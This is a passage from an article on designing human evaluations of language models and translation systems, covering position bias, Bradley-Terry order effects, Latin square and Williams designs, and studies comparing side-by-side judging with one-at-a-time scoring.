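If $s$ is the same in every comparison, dilution never changes which model is ahead. If $s$ varies, for instance because raters stop reading when the responses are long, dilution can change a ranking. Suppose A truly beats a baseline model in 62 per cent of comparisons and B beats it in 60 per cent. If 40 per cent of the votes on A follow position but only 10 per cent of the votes on B do, the observed win rates are 57 and 59 per cent, and B appears stronger.

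### Showing one rater both orders

Showing half the comparisons in each order cancels position bias but doesn't reveal which votes it affected. To find out, organisers can show a rater the same two responses again with the sides swapped. A rater with a firm preference picks the same response again, while one who follows position picks the same side.

Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, used this method on surveys in which people choose between two profiles, such as political candidates described by lists of attributes. They reran eight published studies and added a sixth task that repeated the first with the two profiles' sides swapped. On average, people chose the same profile both times in 77 per cent of cases.

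In their model, each answer has a probability $\tau$ of being the opposite of what the person prefers. A true share $\rho$ then appears as $\rho(1-2\tau)+\tau$, which is the dilution formula with $s=2\tau$. If errors in the two answers are independent, the answers agree with probability $1-2\tau(1-\tau)$. Agreement of 77 per cent then implies that $\tau$ is about 0.13 and $s$ about 27 per cent. If all the disagreement came from people who always picked the same side, $s$ would be 23 per cent. A true win rate of 60 per cent would appear as about 57 per cent in the first case and 58 per cent in the second.

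Clayton and colleagues correct the estimate by subtracting $\tau$ from the observed share and dividing by $1-2\tau$. With $\tau=0.1$, this turns 58 per cent back into 60. But the division increases the lead and the margin of error by the same factor, so the correction doesn't make a real difference easier to detect.

Raters who see a comparison twice may remember their first verdict and repeat it, which makes them look more consistent than they are. None of the 9,472 respondents in these surveys reported noticing the repetition, but they were choosing between similar lists of attributes, with several other tasks between the two showings. A letter that asks a landlord for £6,000 instead of £600 is probably easier to recognise.

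A new prompt adds more information than a second verdict on the same pair, so it is better to repeat only a small part of the comparisons, as a check on the raters, than to show every pair twice.

### An order term in the Bradley-Terry model

When the data cover many models, analysts can estimate the position effect together with the models' strengths. Davidson and Beaver proposed the standard method in 1977. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, write it as

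$$P(i \text{ beats } j \mid i \text{ first})=\frac{\gamma\,\pi_i}{\gamma\,\pi_i+\pi_j}$$

Here $\pi_i=e^{\theta_i}$ is the strength of model $i$, and $\gamma$ multiplies the odds of whichever response comes first. A value of 1 means no position effect, and a value below 1 favours the second response. The fitting procedure chooses $\gamma$ so that the predicted number of wins from first position equals the observed number. Standard software can do this, including the R package BradleyTerry2, described in *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025).

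If $\gamma$ is 1.5, the model presented first wins 60 per cent of the time against an equally strong model. On the chess rating scale that Arena uses, this advantage equals about 70 points, ten times the gap between the top two models in November 2026.

In this formula, position matters less when the models are far apart. With the same $\gamma$, a model that would win 90 per cent of votes without a position effect wins 93 per cent from first position and 86 per cent from second, a gap of 7 points, compared with 20 for an even match. If 20 per cent of votes always went to the first response, the gap would be 20 points for every pair. Lopsided pairs can therefore help show whether raters lean slightly towards one side or some of them ignore the responses.

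If this formula is right, the plain win rate from a balanced study is slightly too close to 50 per cent. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that averaging the two orders shrinks every preference towards an even split but never changes which response is ahead. The method is meant for automated judges, but the algebra applies equally to people. With $\gamma=1.5$, a true win rate of 60 per cent becomes 59.6 per cent. It becomes 56 per cent if the order effect is so strong that the response shown first wins 82 per cent of matches between equally good responses. Fitting the order term recovers the original 60 per cent.

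The order-effect term can be estimated only if the data contain a suitable mix of orders. Showing one pair in both orders is sufficient if votes link all the models, directly or through other models. Comparing three models with one another also works, even if each pair appears in only one order. For example, if A always comes before B, B before C, and A before C, the log-odds of the first two contests add up to A's true advantage over C plus two order effects. The log-odds of the third contest equal the same advantage plus one order effect, so subtracting them from the sum leaves the order effect.

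If an evaluation compares two new models only with two old ones, and always shows the new model on the left, no number of votes can separate a preference for the new models from a preference for the left position.

The order term also can't capture a bias toward a property of the response itself, such as length, because a response is equally long in either position. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparisons in both orders identify the position effect, but no number of them can separate a preference for length from a preference for quality when each item has a fixed length.

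### Latin squares

When raters score responses one at a time, four models can be shown in 24 different orders, too many for a small study to use equally often. A Latin square needs only four orders. Yates (1936), in *Incomplete Randomized Blocks*, defines it as an arrangement in which each treatment occurs exactly once in every row and every column. Here the rows are raters, the columns are positions and the treatments are models.

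| Rater | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | B | C | D | A |
| 3 | C | D | A | B |
| 4 | D | A | B | C |

This plan cancels differences in severity. It also cancels a general drift, such as raters becoming stricter as they tire, because each model appears once in each position. To randomise the plan, Yates shuffles the rows, the columns, or both, and then randomly assigns the treatments to the letters.

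This square protects poorly against sequence effects, because B comes directly after A for three of the four raters. Suppose A's letters are so good that raters score the next letter 0.4 points lower by contrast. B's average then falls by 0.3 points, while the averages for C and D don't change.

### Williams designs

*Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments* (Williams, 1949) showed how to choose the rows so that every model also follows every other model equally often.

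| Rater | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

All twelve ordered pairs of neighbours, from AB to DC, occur exactly once. B, C and D each follow A once and each lose 0.1 points on average, so the comparison among these three is fair. A still has a 0.1-point advantage over each of them because it never follows itself. The analyst can remove this remaining bias with a regression that includes the preceding model, since the plan contains every combination needed to estimate its effect.

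The design needs one sequence per model when the number of models is even, and two per model when it is odd. Four models therefore need four raters or a multiple of four, while five models need ten. Sailer's R function *williams* generates these plans. The saving over using every possible order grows quickly with the number of items. In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026) varied the order of ten options in language model prompts using ten of the more than 3.6 million possible sequences.

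The basic design accounts only for the effect of the immediately preceding response. For cases where earlier responses also matter, Williams gives plans with $n(n-1)$ sequences for $n$ models (twelve for four models) when $n$ is a prime or a power of a prime.

### When a rater cannot judge every model

A rater may have the patience to judge three long responses to a prompt but not six. Yates devised a plan for such cases, now called a balanced incomplete block design. Each rater judges only some of the models, but every pair of models is judged together by the same number of raters. Ten raters are enough to compare six models this way if each rater judges three.

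| Rater | Models | Rater | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C | 6 | B C F |
| 2 | A B D | 7 | B D E |
| 3 | A C E | 8 | B E F |
| 4 | A D F | 9 | C D E |
| 5 | A E F | 10 | C D F |

The number of meetings per pair is

$$\lambda=\frac{r(k-1)}{t-1}$$

where $t$ is the number of models, $k$ the number each rater judges and $r$ the number of ratings per model. Here it is 5 × 2/5, or 2. Since $\lambda$ must be a whole number, many combinations of models and group sizes need far more raters than this one.

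Plain averages would be unfair, because a harsh first rater lowers only the scores of A, B and C. The analyst instead multiplies A's total score by three, subtracts the sum of all scores given by the five raters who judged A, and divides by twelve. The result shows how far A lies above or below the average of the six models. If one of those raters takes a point off every score, the tripled total and the raters' sum both fall by three, so the rater's harshness doesn't change the result.

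If ratings are equally noisy, this plan needs five ratings per model to match the precision of four in a study where every rater judges all six models. Smaller groups may still be better if raters judge three responses more carefully than six.

In a side-by-side comparison, each group contains two models. Yates compared two ways of allocating such comparisons. With six models and 150 comparisons, organisers can compare each of the 15 pairs ten times, or compare a single baseline with each of its five rivals 30 times. Both plans estimate the difference between the baseline and a rival equally precisely. The all-pairs plan estimates the difference between two rivals with the same precision, whereas the baseline plan doubles the variance of that estimate. To balance positions too, the all-pairs plan would show each pair five times in each order.

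### When the effects are unequal

The order effect may depend on which two models are compared. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, criticises the assumption of a constant effect and lets it rise or fall with the average strength of the two competitors. Glickman's example is chess, where strong players may make better use of the white pieces, although the evidence from 11,802 decisive games was inconclusive. If raters' reliance on position varies in this way, a single $\gamma$ corrects some pairs too much and others too little. Showing each pair equally often in both orders is safer, because each model then gets the advantage equally often, however large it is.

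Counterbalancing does not fully correct for position when one model gains more from a good position than the other. Suppose model A is truly better than model B by 0.2 points, and coming first adds 0.3 points to A's score but only 0.1 to B's, perhaps because A's opening sentences are its best part. A leads by 0.5 points when it comes first and by 0.1 when B does. The average over both orders is 0.3, which is 50% more than the true lead.

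Side-by-side votes on two models can't reveal this problem, because they provide only two win rates, one for each order. With more models, analysts can use an extension that Butler and Whelan describe, which gives each model one strength for first position and another for second. This doubles the number of strengths to estimate, and there is no longer a single ranking, because A may be the stronger model in first position and B in second.

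Counterbalancing controls sequence effects that are symmetric, meaning they change both conditions' scores by the same amount. In an example from *Carryover Effects*, an online statistics tutorial, one condition scores 8 when it comes first and 10 when it comes second, while the other scores 5 and 7. Both gain two points from coming second, so the averages of 9 and 6 preserve the true difference of three. *The Problem of Carryover Effects*, from the same tutorial, gives practice and fatigue as likely causes of symmetric effects.

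Counterbalancing can't correct for contrast, because contrast widens the gap between two models in both orders. Suppose the better model's score rises from 8 to 10 when it follows the weaker one, and the weaker model's score falls from 5 to 3 when it follows the better one. If raters see each order equally often, the models average 9 and 4, so the difference grows from three points to five.

The analyst can avoid the distortion by using only the first response each rater judged, because no earlier response could have affected that rating. But this discards half the data and all the benefit of blocking. In the earlier example of 200 raters who each judged one pair, it would leave 100 unrelated ratings per model and raise the standard error from 0.084 to 0.173. This lowers expected squared error only if the sequence effect distorts the lead by more than about 0.15 points.

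## Experiments that compare side-by-side with one-at-a-time judging

Blocking by rater removes a rater's severity from the comparison between two responses, whether the rater sees them on one screen or a week apart. Showing them together may help further, because people may compare more reliably than they score, as many researchers believe. Several experiments have tested this belief by collecting both comparisons and individual scores for the same outputs.

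### Translators who judged in three ways

Song and colleagues had professional translators judge translations of news texts in three settings. The translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, or said which of two translations was better without marking errors. The study compared ten pairs of systems, five per language pair, and the two systems in each pair had similar scores on an automatic metric. Each document had the same three translators in all three settings.

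| | Marking errors, one at a time | Marking errors, side by side | Simple ranking, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese-English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English-German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese-English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English-German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| System pairs with a significant difference | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Time per translation | baseline | about 20% more | about 60% less |

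The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters always agree on the better translation (or on a tie) and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Marking errors side by side raised alpha noticeably for German and slightly for Chinese, while simple ranking hardly changed it. But Song and colleagues report that neither side-by-side setting significantly increased agreement among these experts.

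Simple ranking nevertheless seems efficient. All three settings put the same system ahead in nine of the ten pairs, and ranking found a significant difference in more of them. Ranking also took 60 per cent less time per translation, so the same budget buys two and a half times as many judgments.

The largest change was in how consistently translators marked a faulty phrase that appeared in both translations. In Chinese-English, they marked it in both in 27 per cent of cases when they saw one translation at a time, and in 68 per cent when they saw two together. In English-German, the figure rose from 45 to 79 per cent.

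The order of the settings was not balanced, however. The one-at-a-time annotations date from 2023 and the side-by-side ones from 2024, so a year of practice or some memory of the texts could account for part of the gain. Consistency also rose between translations that had never appeared together, from 27 to 47 per cent in Chinese-English and from 46 to 64 per cent in English-German. Song and colleagues suggest that judging translations side by side sharpened the translators' standards in general, but practice could have done the same. Consistency rose even more between translations that did appear together, by about 21 additional points in Chinese-English and 16 in English-German. This extra rise is better evidence for the effect of seeing both translations, since consistency had been almost the same for both groups of pairs before the change.

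Song and colleagues also don't report which system's translation appeared on the left. If it was always the same system's, a slight preference for the left shared by the translators would have raised their agreement, and so alpha, and distorted the ranking. If the sides varied from one translator to the next, the same preference would have lowered alpha.

The benefit also depended on segment length. On the shortest third of the English-German segments, which averaged 11 words, alpha was 0.31 for simple ranking and 0.19 for one-at-a-time marking. On the longest third, which averaged 129 words, ranking did worse, with 0.16 against 0.23. In Chinese-English, the advantage of ranking almost disappeared on the longest segments. Chatbot answers often run to several hundred words, so results from short translations may overstate the advantage of side-by-side comparison for judging them.

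### When scoring one bot works better

An earlier experiment by Smith and colleagues compared five methods of evaluating dialogue agents and found that none was best overall. For the first two methods, crowdworkers chatted with a single bot, judging each reply as it came and then scoring the whole conversation at the end. In the third, they chose between two bots' replies at every turn. In the last two, they read a pair of finished conversations and chose the better speaker. These conversations were between a person and a bot in one method and between two copies of the same bot in the other.

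The researchers compared BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, with three variants: one with no minimum reply length, one with only 90 million parameters, and one without the final training on dialogue. They expected BlenderBot to be better each time, so they took a higher win rate as a sign of a more sensitive method. The table averages its win rates over three questions: which bot people preferred, which seemed more human, and which was more interesting. The figures in brackets show how much the win rate typically varied, in percentage points, between batches of 45 minutes' work.

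| Method | Against no minimum length | Against smaller model | Against no dialogue training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between replies | 68% (10) | 53% (8) | 80% (11) |
| Choosing between bots' conversations with themselves | 79% (9) | 56% (9) | 64% (6) |
| Judging one bot's replies | 56% (17) | 55% (16) | 62% (15) |
| Scoring one bot's conversation | 61% (14) | 63% (15) | 71% (16) |

For the two single-bot methods, the win rate is how often a randomly drawn result for BlenderBot beats a randomly drawn result for its rival. When judges chose between conversations that people had held with the bots, BlenderBot's win rates were 80, 59 and 61 per cent, but Smith and colleagues did not calculate the variation for this method.

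Dividing BlenderBot's lead over 50 per cent by the variation gives a rough measure of what a method can detect in a fixed amount of working time. Choosing between replies best detected the missing dialogue training, with a lead nearly three times the variation. Smith and colleagues think nonsensical replies are most obvious to someone in the middle of the conversation. Choosing between whole conversations best detected the missing minimum length, probably because a difference in length is obvious when both conversations are on the screen.

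Scoring a whole conversation worked best for comparing the larger model with the smaller one, which differed only slightly in quality. Even there, the lead was smaller than the variation, so a single batch of work would often have given the wrong result. The larger model also may not have been better. An earlier comparison, in which each model talked to itself, had found no significant difference between the two, so a method that gives the larger model a higher win rate is not necessarily more accurate.

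Smith and colleagues also put the single-bot methods at a disadvantage by treating the two bots' scores as unrelated in their significance tests, which gives up any benefit from having the same person rate both. Their experiment therefore can't show whether comparison did well because people saw both bots together or because one person judged both.

### Seeing both responses or sharing a rater

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same raters judge responses both ways. Thirty-three graduate students judged two chatbot responses to each of 720 prompts, with two students per pair of responses. They scored each response on its own from 1 to 5 and, at a different time and in a new order, said which of the two was better and by how much.

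Comparing the two scores a student gave yields an implied preference, which isn't affected by how severe the student is overall. Agreement between students was 0.38 for these implied preferences and 0.40 for direct ones, measured by weighted kappa, where 0 and 1 mean the same as they do for alpha. Agreement was 0.48 on the scores themselves and 0.43 on the direction and size of the direct preferences. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that their data do not support the common assumption that preferences are higher quality than scores.

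Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, found a larger gain with Chinese paintings. Fifteen experts, in three panels of five, scored 50 paintings each on five qualities and then compared 612 pairs of the same paintings. Agreement on the same pairs was 0.31 for preferences implied by the scores and 0.37 for direct preferences. But the experts always scored the paintings first and rested for two days before comparing them, so they already knew the paintings by then.

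*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of seeing several outputs together. Professional translators marked errors in ten Japanese versions of each English document, nine by machines and one by a human, and scored each version from 0 to 100. Every translator who worked on a document judged all its versions, but saw one, two, three or four at a time. The researchers randomised the order of these conditions and of the versions.

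Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three versions at a time, which cut the average time per segment from 78 to 54 seconds. The typical gap between two translators' scores for the same version also fell, from 20 points to 17. With two or four versions on the screen, the gap was 19 points.

The gain in precision is less convincing than the gain in time. The best system's average score was 22.4 points above the worst system's when translators saw one version at a time, but only 18.7 points above when they saw three. Their disagreement shrank by about as much as the differences they were supposed to detect. Rankings based on part of the data matched the full ranking about equally well in both conditions (correlation 0.80 with one version and 0.81 with three). Translators also marked fewer errors when they saw three versions, 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9, which may explain some of the time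 saved.

Automated judges show a similar trade-off. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), language models generally ranked translations more accurately when they received two at once rather than one at a time. When judging pairs, they missed more errors, but a larger share of the errors they marked were real.

When the same people judge both outputs, showing the outputs together has increased agreement by anywhere from almost nothing to a moderate amount. Using the same rater for both may matter more. Zhao and colleagues' experts gave average scores ranging from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. Some of this variation reflects differences between the sets of paintings, but blocking by rater removes the part that comes from some experts scoring more harshly than others. An organiser who can't show responses together, for instance because they are too long, can therefore keep much of the benefit through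 pseudo-side-by-side assignment.

### Agreement and accuracy

Critics of side-by-side comparison point out that raters can agree and still be wrong. If everyone prefers the left-hand response, or the longer one, agreement will be high. Testing accuracy requires a standard outside the ratings, and the available standards are imperfect.

Zhao and colleagues used paintings that experts had sorted through discussion into good, medium and poor groups. When they drew one painting from each group, rankings based on comparisons put the three in the right order 92 per cent of the time, against 86 per cent for rankings based on scores. This favours comparison, but the right order was itself based on expert opinion.

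*How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (2024) took professional human translations as the standard and tested whether evaluators preferred them to the best systems' output. Picking the best and worst from a set worked best for high-quality translations. The value of numerical scores depended heavily on the evaluators' expertise, and error marking was partly inadequate for literary texts. Comparison may therefore help students or crowdworkers more than it helps experts. Steen and Markert found that the better format for judging summaries depended on which quality of a summary people were judging.

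Song and colleagues provide evidence that comparing translations side by side can reveal real errors. In Chinese-English, the count of major accuracy errors rose from 2,120 to 3,027 when translators saw two versions together, partly because they moved errors from other categories into this one. But when the researchers reviewed 50 segments from one system, they also found many accuracy errors that the translators had missed when they saw the translation alone. In English-German, the count hardly changed.

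Perhaps the two formats measure different things, and neither is more accurate. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's data, a student's direct preference matched the one implied by the same student's scores in only 60 per cent of cases. Items that divided students in one format were also often uncontroversial in the other.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, report even lower agreement between the two formats. They collected scores and comparisons for 500 pairs of responses to instructions, and the two formats produced the same verdict on only 41 per cent. Most of the mismatches involved a tie in one format and a winner in the other, but in 14 per cent of all pairs the two formats produced opposite winners. One group of 13 crowdworkers gave the scores and another made the comparisons, so these figures include ordinary disagreement between people.

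In one example, raters who compared the two responses side by side preferred the denser text and found the other dull. Raters who scored each response on its own marked the dense text down because they thought it departed from the instructions. Seeing an alternative apparently changed what raters paid attention to.

Such differences can affect the result of an evaluation. Bansal and colleagues tested two versions of a system that picks the best of 64 answers from the same language model. One version was trained on comparisons and the other on scores. When people compared the answers with those of a reference model, the version trained on comparisons had a win rate of 45.1 per cent, against 39.2 per cent for the other. When people scored the answers singly, the version trained on scores was ahead by 0.7 points. The reversal needs confirmation, because with 553 instructions a lead of 5.9 points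 in win rate is only about two standard errors, ignoring pairing.

When the two formats disagree, the right one depends on the purpose of the evaluation. One-at-a-time rating resembles ordinary chatbot use, where a person usually sees only one answer, while side-by-side judging resembles a company's choice between two models.

### What comparison leaves out

In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), fifteen keen readers compared passages from published human translations of novels with machine versions. They preferred the human translation in 522 of 772 comparisons (68 per cent), but on the whole they found the machine translation "fine". The win rate alone could not have shown this, because two excellent translations or two barely readable ones could have produced the same figure.

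Organisers can show two responses together and still measure absolute quality, because they can ask for more than a preference. Song and colleagues' translators marked errors in both translations, which gave each system a score. One system appeared in two different English-German pairs, and its standardised score was almost the same in both (−0.29 and −0.31). In Zouhar and colleagues' experiment, showing a stronger version on the same screen lowered a score by only about half a point out of 100. However, scores from different displays are not interchangeable. The weakest system averaged 58.0 points when versions appeared one at a time and 64.5 when they appeared three at a time.

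Zhao and colleagues combine side-by-side and one-at-a-time judging. They fix the scale using a few paintings whose scores the experts largely agreed on, then use the comparisons to order the rest.

Ranking many items by comparison takes a lot of time. The fifteen experts spent about 7 hours in total on scoring and 108 on comparing. One expert's comparisons took about 7 hours and produced rankings that correlated at 0.86 with the full panel's comparison rankings. Three experts' scores took less than an hour and a half in total and produced rankings that correlated at 0.91 with the full panel's scoring rankings. Comparison saved time in Song and colleagues' study because there were only two translations to rank. With 50 candidates, the number of pairs outweighs any gain in the quality of each judgment.

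### Near-equal responses

If raters must choose between two responses that seem equally good to them, some of their choices will be guesses. The cost is easy to estimate for two evenly matched models. Suppose raters can't separate the responses in a share $t$ of comparisons. If they guess, each vote has a variance of 1/4. If they may declare a tie, which counts as half a win, the variance falls to

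$$\frac{1-t}{4}$$

Raters in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study had no preference in 20 per cent of cases. At that rate, forcing a choice requires 25 per cent more votes to reach the same precision.

A tie option can also lose information, because raters who feel unsure may still choose the better response slightly more often than not if forced to choose. In one of Song and colleagues' English-German pairs, the translators declared a tie in 37 per cent of simple rankings, and the difference between the systems was not significant. Both error-marking settings found a significant difference between the same systems, in the opposite direction.

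One-at-a-time judging also has trouble with near-equal responses. When raters mark errors, two translations rarely get exactly the same penalty, so a rater who overlooks a shared mistake in one of them creates a difference where none exists. This probably explains why one-at-a-time marking produced ties in only 7 per cent of cases. A coarse scale instead creates ties between responses that differ. In Bansal and colleagues' study, combined scores on a scale from 1 to 7 left 41 per cent of pairs tied, compared with 31 per cent when people compared the responses directly.

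## Resampled and simulated studies of how raters are assigned

The gain from pairing and blocking depends on how much raters and prompts vary, which organisers rarely know in advance. Researchers can estimate this gain by collecting many more ratings than a normal study needs and using them to simulate smaller studies. They draw a subset of the ratings under one assignment rule and rank the systems, then draw another subset under the same rule and check whether the ranking holds. When they don't have enough real ratings, they fit a statistical model to the ones they have and use it to generate artificial ratings.

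### Replaying a translation evaluation

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) applied this method to translations of English texts into German and Chinese. Professional translators saw one translation at a time and marked its errors, which a formula converted into a penalty score. The study covered 15 systems for German and 13 for Chinese, including one human translation in each language. Three raters, from a pool of seven for German and six for Chinese, judged every system's version of a given document. The 181 documents yielded nearly 140,000 ratings of individual segments, most of them one sentence long.

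These raters often ranked the systems differently on a single document. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.40 per document between two raters in English-German and 0.29 in English-Chinese. Over all the documents that both raters had judged, it rose to 0.69 in English-German and 0.85 in English-Chinese. Even at 0.85, two raters ordered about one in thirteen pairs of systems differently.

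To measure how well a design overcomes such disagreement, Riley and colleagues define the stable ranking probability. They simulate many studies with the same design and compare them two at a time. A comparison succeeds only if every significant difference between systems in the first study has the same direction in the second, where it needn't be significant.

$$\text{SRP}=\frac{\text{ordered pairs of studies in which the second confirms every significant lead in the first}}{\text{all ordered pairs of studies}}$$

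The measure is strict because most system pairs in the data were easy to tell apart, and an average correlation between rankings would mostly reflect those easy pairs. *STABLEVAL* (2026) uses a related criterion for ranking AI agents, under which a method is perfectly stable if dropping some of the raters never changes the ranking.

Stable ranking probability has two weaknesses. A study that finds no significant difference has nothing to confirm, so it counts as stable however noisy it is. The simulated studies also overlap, because each translation has only three ratings to draw from. Two studies that use one rating per translation of the same documents share about a third of their ratings, so a real repetition with new raters would agree less often. The measure is better for comparing designs than for predicting how often a result will replicate.

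### Who judges which outputs

Riley and colleagues compared three ways of assigning translations to raters. With no grouping, they assigned each translation separately, so a lenient rater could receive more of one system's output than of another's. With system-balanced grouping, every rater judged equally many translations from each system, but not necessarily of the same documents. With pseudo-side-by-side assignment, one rater judged all the systems' translations of a document.

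Pseudo-side-by-side assignment produced much more stable rankings than no grouping at every study size, and in English-German it roughly doubled the stable ranking probability. System-balanced grouping achieved much of this gain, but its rankings were generally less stable than those from pseudo-side-by-side assignment. The variance formulas predict this order, because only pseudo-side-by-side assignment also cancels a rater's reaction to a particular document.

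The better rule adds no work for any rater. Zouhar and colleagues also used it, and they added two duplicate versions of each document to measure how much a translator's scores differ for identical text.

### An even or uneven workload

Crowdsourcing platforms often let people do as many tasks as they like, so a few fast workers may supply most of the ratings. Riley and colleagues tested the effect by varying how evenly the simulated raters shared the work. At the most uneven setting their data allowed, three of the seven English-German raters, or two of the six English-Chinese raters, did all the rating.

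Rankings were more stable with even workloads in English-German, but with very uneven workloads in English-Chinese. Riley and colleagues attribute this to the English-Chinese raters, who differed widely on single documents but largely agreed once each had judged many. Giving half the documents to one rater therefore produces much the same ranking whoever that rater is. If three raters split those documents, each judges too few for the disagreements to average out.

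The overlap between simulated studies may also have favoured uneven workloads. The English-Chinese documents formed two sets, each with its own three raters. If one person judges each set, only nine different studies of the same documents are possible, so about one in nine pairs of simulated studies is identical and must agree.

Riley and colleagues still recommend giving each rater an equal share of the work, along with clear guidelines and training to reduce disagreement on single documents. Equal shares are also better in theory, because they limit how much any one rater's tastes affect the results. Repetitions that draw on the same small pool of raters can't fully show this benefit.

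### Rescaling harsh and lenient raters

Analysts can also try to remove differences in severity after the study. The usual method is z-score normalisation, which replaces a score $x$ from rater $r$ with

$$z=\frac{x-\bar x_r}{s_r}$$

where $\bar x_r$ is the average of that rater's scores and $s_r$ is their standard deviation. Every rater then has an average of 0 and a spread of 1.

In studies that already used pseudo-side-by-side assignment and even workloads, Riley and colleagues found that z-scores improved stability, but often only slightly. This is because when a rater judges all systems on the same documents, subtracting the rater's average lowers every system's score by the same amount and doesn't change the ranking. Only dividing by $s_r$ has an effect, which is to prevent a rater who gives very large penalties from dominating the average.

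Z-score normalisation helped much more when the study design was poor. It raised stability considerably in studies without grouping, and in English-Chinese it could close the gap to pseudo-side-by-side assignment. It also helped studies with very uneven workloads, but in English-German these were still less stable than unnormalised studies with even workloads.

Riley and colleagues also tried two other corrections. Multiplying each rater's scores so that all raters had the same average worked slightly less well than z-scores in ungrouped studies. Giving more weight to raters who marked more errors, on the theory that they had overlooked fewer, made little difference.

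Normalisation can replace blocking only if every rater received a similar mix of systems and documents. If one rater scores all of model A's letters and another scores all of model B's, both models average exactly 0 after normalisation, which erases the difference the study was meant to measure. A rater who happens to get difficult prompts will also look harsh, and their scores will be wrongly corrected. Z-scores also can't remove a rater's preference for one model's style, because they adjust the rater's whole scale.

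### Sixty people judge summaries

Steen and Markert recruited native English speakers from Prolific, a crowdsourcing platform, rather than professional translators, who are unusually well-trained raters. The recruits judged summaries of 100 news articles, each summarised by four programs and a human writer. The block design described earlier required 60 raters, three for each of the 20 blocks, and produced 1,500 judgments per task.

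Steen and Markert had people judge summaries for coherence in one task and for repetition in another. For each task, they collected scores from 1 to 7 and, in a separate study, rankings of an article's five summaries from best to worst.

| | Coherence, scores | Coherence, ranking | Repetition, scores | Repetition, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on single summaries (alpha) | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
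| Correlation between two half-studies | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Ranking worked better for coherence and needed less working time to reach a given precision. Scoring worked better for repetition. Most summaries repeated nothing and received the top score of 7, but the ranking format didn't allow ties, so people had to order equally good summaries. Several said this was difficult.

The second row of the table compares the systems' average scores in two halves of the data that shared neither raters nor articles. The halves agreed closely even though individual raters did not, because averaging over 30 people removes most of their differences. A comparison of systems can therefore be reliable even when raters disagree about single responses, as long as there are enough raters.

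### False alarms with few raters

Steen and Markert also used their data to test the statistics that researchers usually apply to such studies. They fitted a mixed-effects model to the scores. For rater $a$, system $s$ and document $d$, it can be written as

$$\log\frac{P(Y\le c)}{P(Y>c)}=\mu_c-(\beta_s+u_a+u_{as}+v_d+v_{ds})$$

The left side is the log-odds that the score $Y$ is at most $c$. The thresholds $\mu_c$ let the steps between neighbouring scores differ in size, since the step from 6 to 7 may mean more to people than the step from 3 to 4. $\beta_s$ is the quality of system $s$, $u_a$ is the rater's general leniency, and $u_{as}$ is that rater's particular liking for system $s$. The last two terms are the corresponding effects of the document.

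They then set $\beta_s$ to the same value for every system and generated artificial scores, so any significant difference between systems was a false alarm. Each simulated study had 100 documents and three judgments per summary. A sound test at the 5 per cent level should give a false alarm in 5 per cent of studies. When only three raters made all the judgments, the t-test and a common randomisation test gave false alarms in about 40 per cent of studies.

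The cause is the clustering of errors described earlier. In the theory section's example with five raters, the ordinary standard error was about half the true one, so a test using it would give a false positive about 32 per cent of the time.

Spreading the same judgments over 60 people brought the rate down to about 8 per cent. It reached 5 per cent only when every rater judged a single document and the analyst averaged the ratings of each document. Recruiting 300 people for one document each is rarely practical, so Steen and Markert suggest either fitting a mixed-effects model or averaging all the scores within a block and applying a simple test to the block averages. These averages are independent if no rater worked on more than one block.

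Neither method can make up for a lack of raters. With the number of judgments held constant, the chance of detecting a real difference fell sharply when only a few raters took part. It fell most for block averages, because three raters form just one block.

Readers of published work can't easily assess this risk. Steen and Markert examined 105 papers from major conferences and journals between 2017 and 2019 that presented new summarization systems. Only 58 of the papers included a human comparison of systems, and these reported 95 studies. The total number of raters was missing for 58 of the studies, and most of the others used five or fewer. Almost half the studies had no statistical test, and the most common tests were the t-test and analysis of variance, both of which assume independent judgments.

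### One rating per item or several

Many organisers ask three people to judge every response and average their verdicts. For a fixed number of ratings, this covers a third as many prompts as using one rater per response.

Riley and colleagues found that studies with one rating per translation were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings per translation and half as many documents. Steen and Markert came to the same conclusion by drawing smaller studies from their summary data. Nested designs, in which each rater has separate documents, predicted the full study's results at least as well as crossed designs of the same size, and usually better. In simulations, nested designs were also more likely to detect real differences, especially in small studies.

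*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) had each translation scored by three people instead of one. The average scores varied less and the ranking of systems changed slightly, but the scores still separated the systems into the same number of groups.

Card and colleagues seem to recommend the opposite. They examined 117 comparisons from 41 papers at the EMNLP 2019 conference. Of the experiments, 57 per cent had three ratings per item and 69 per cent had 100 items or fewer. To find out what such studies can detect, they simulated ratings from mixed-effects models fitted to several large datasets. With the variances typical of most of those datasets, a study with three raters and 100 items could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with lower variances, detecting a difference of 0.05 required ten or more ratings per item. They therefore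 call for larger studies, particularly ones with more raters per item.

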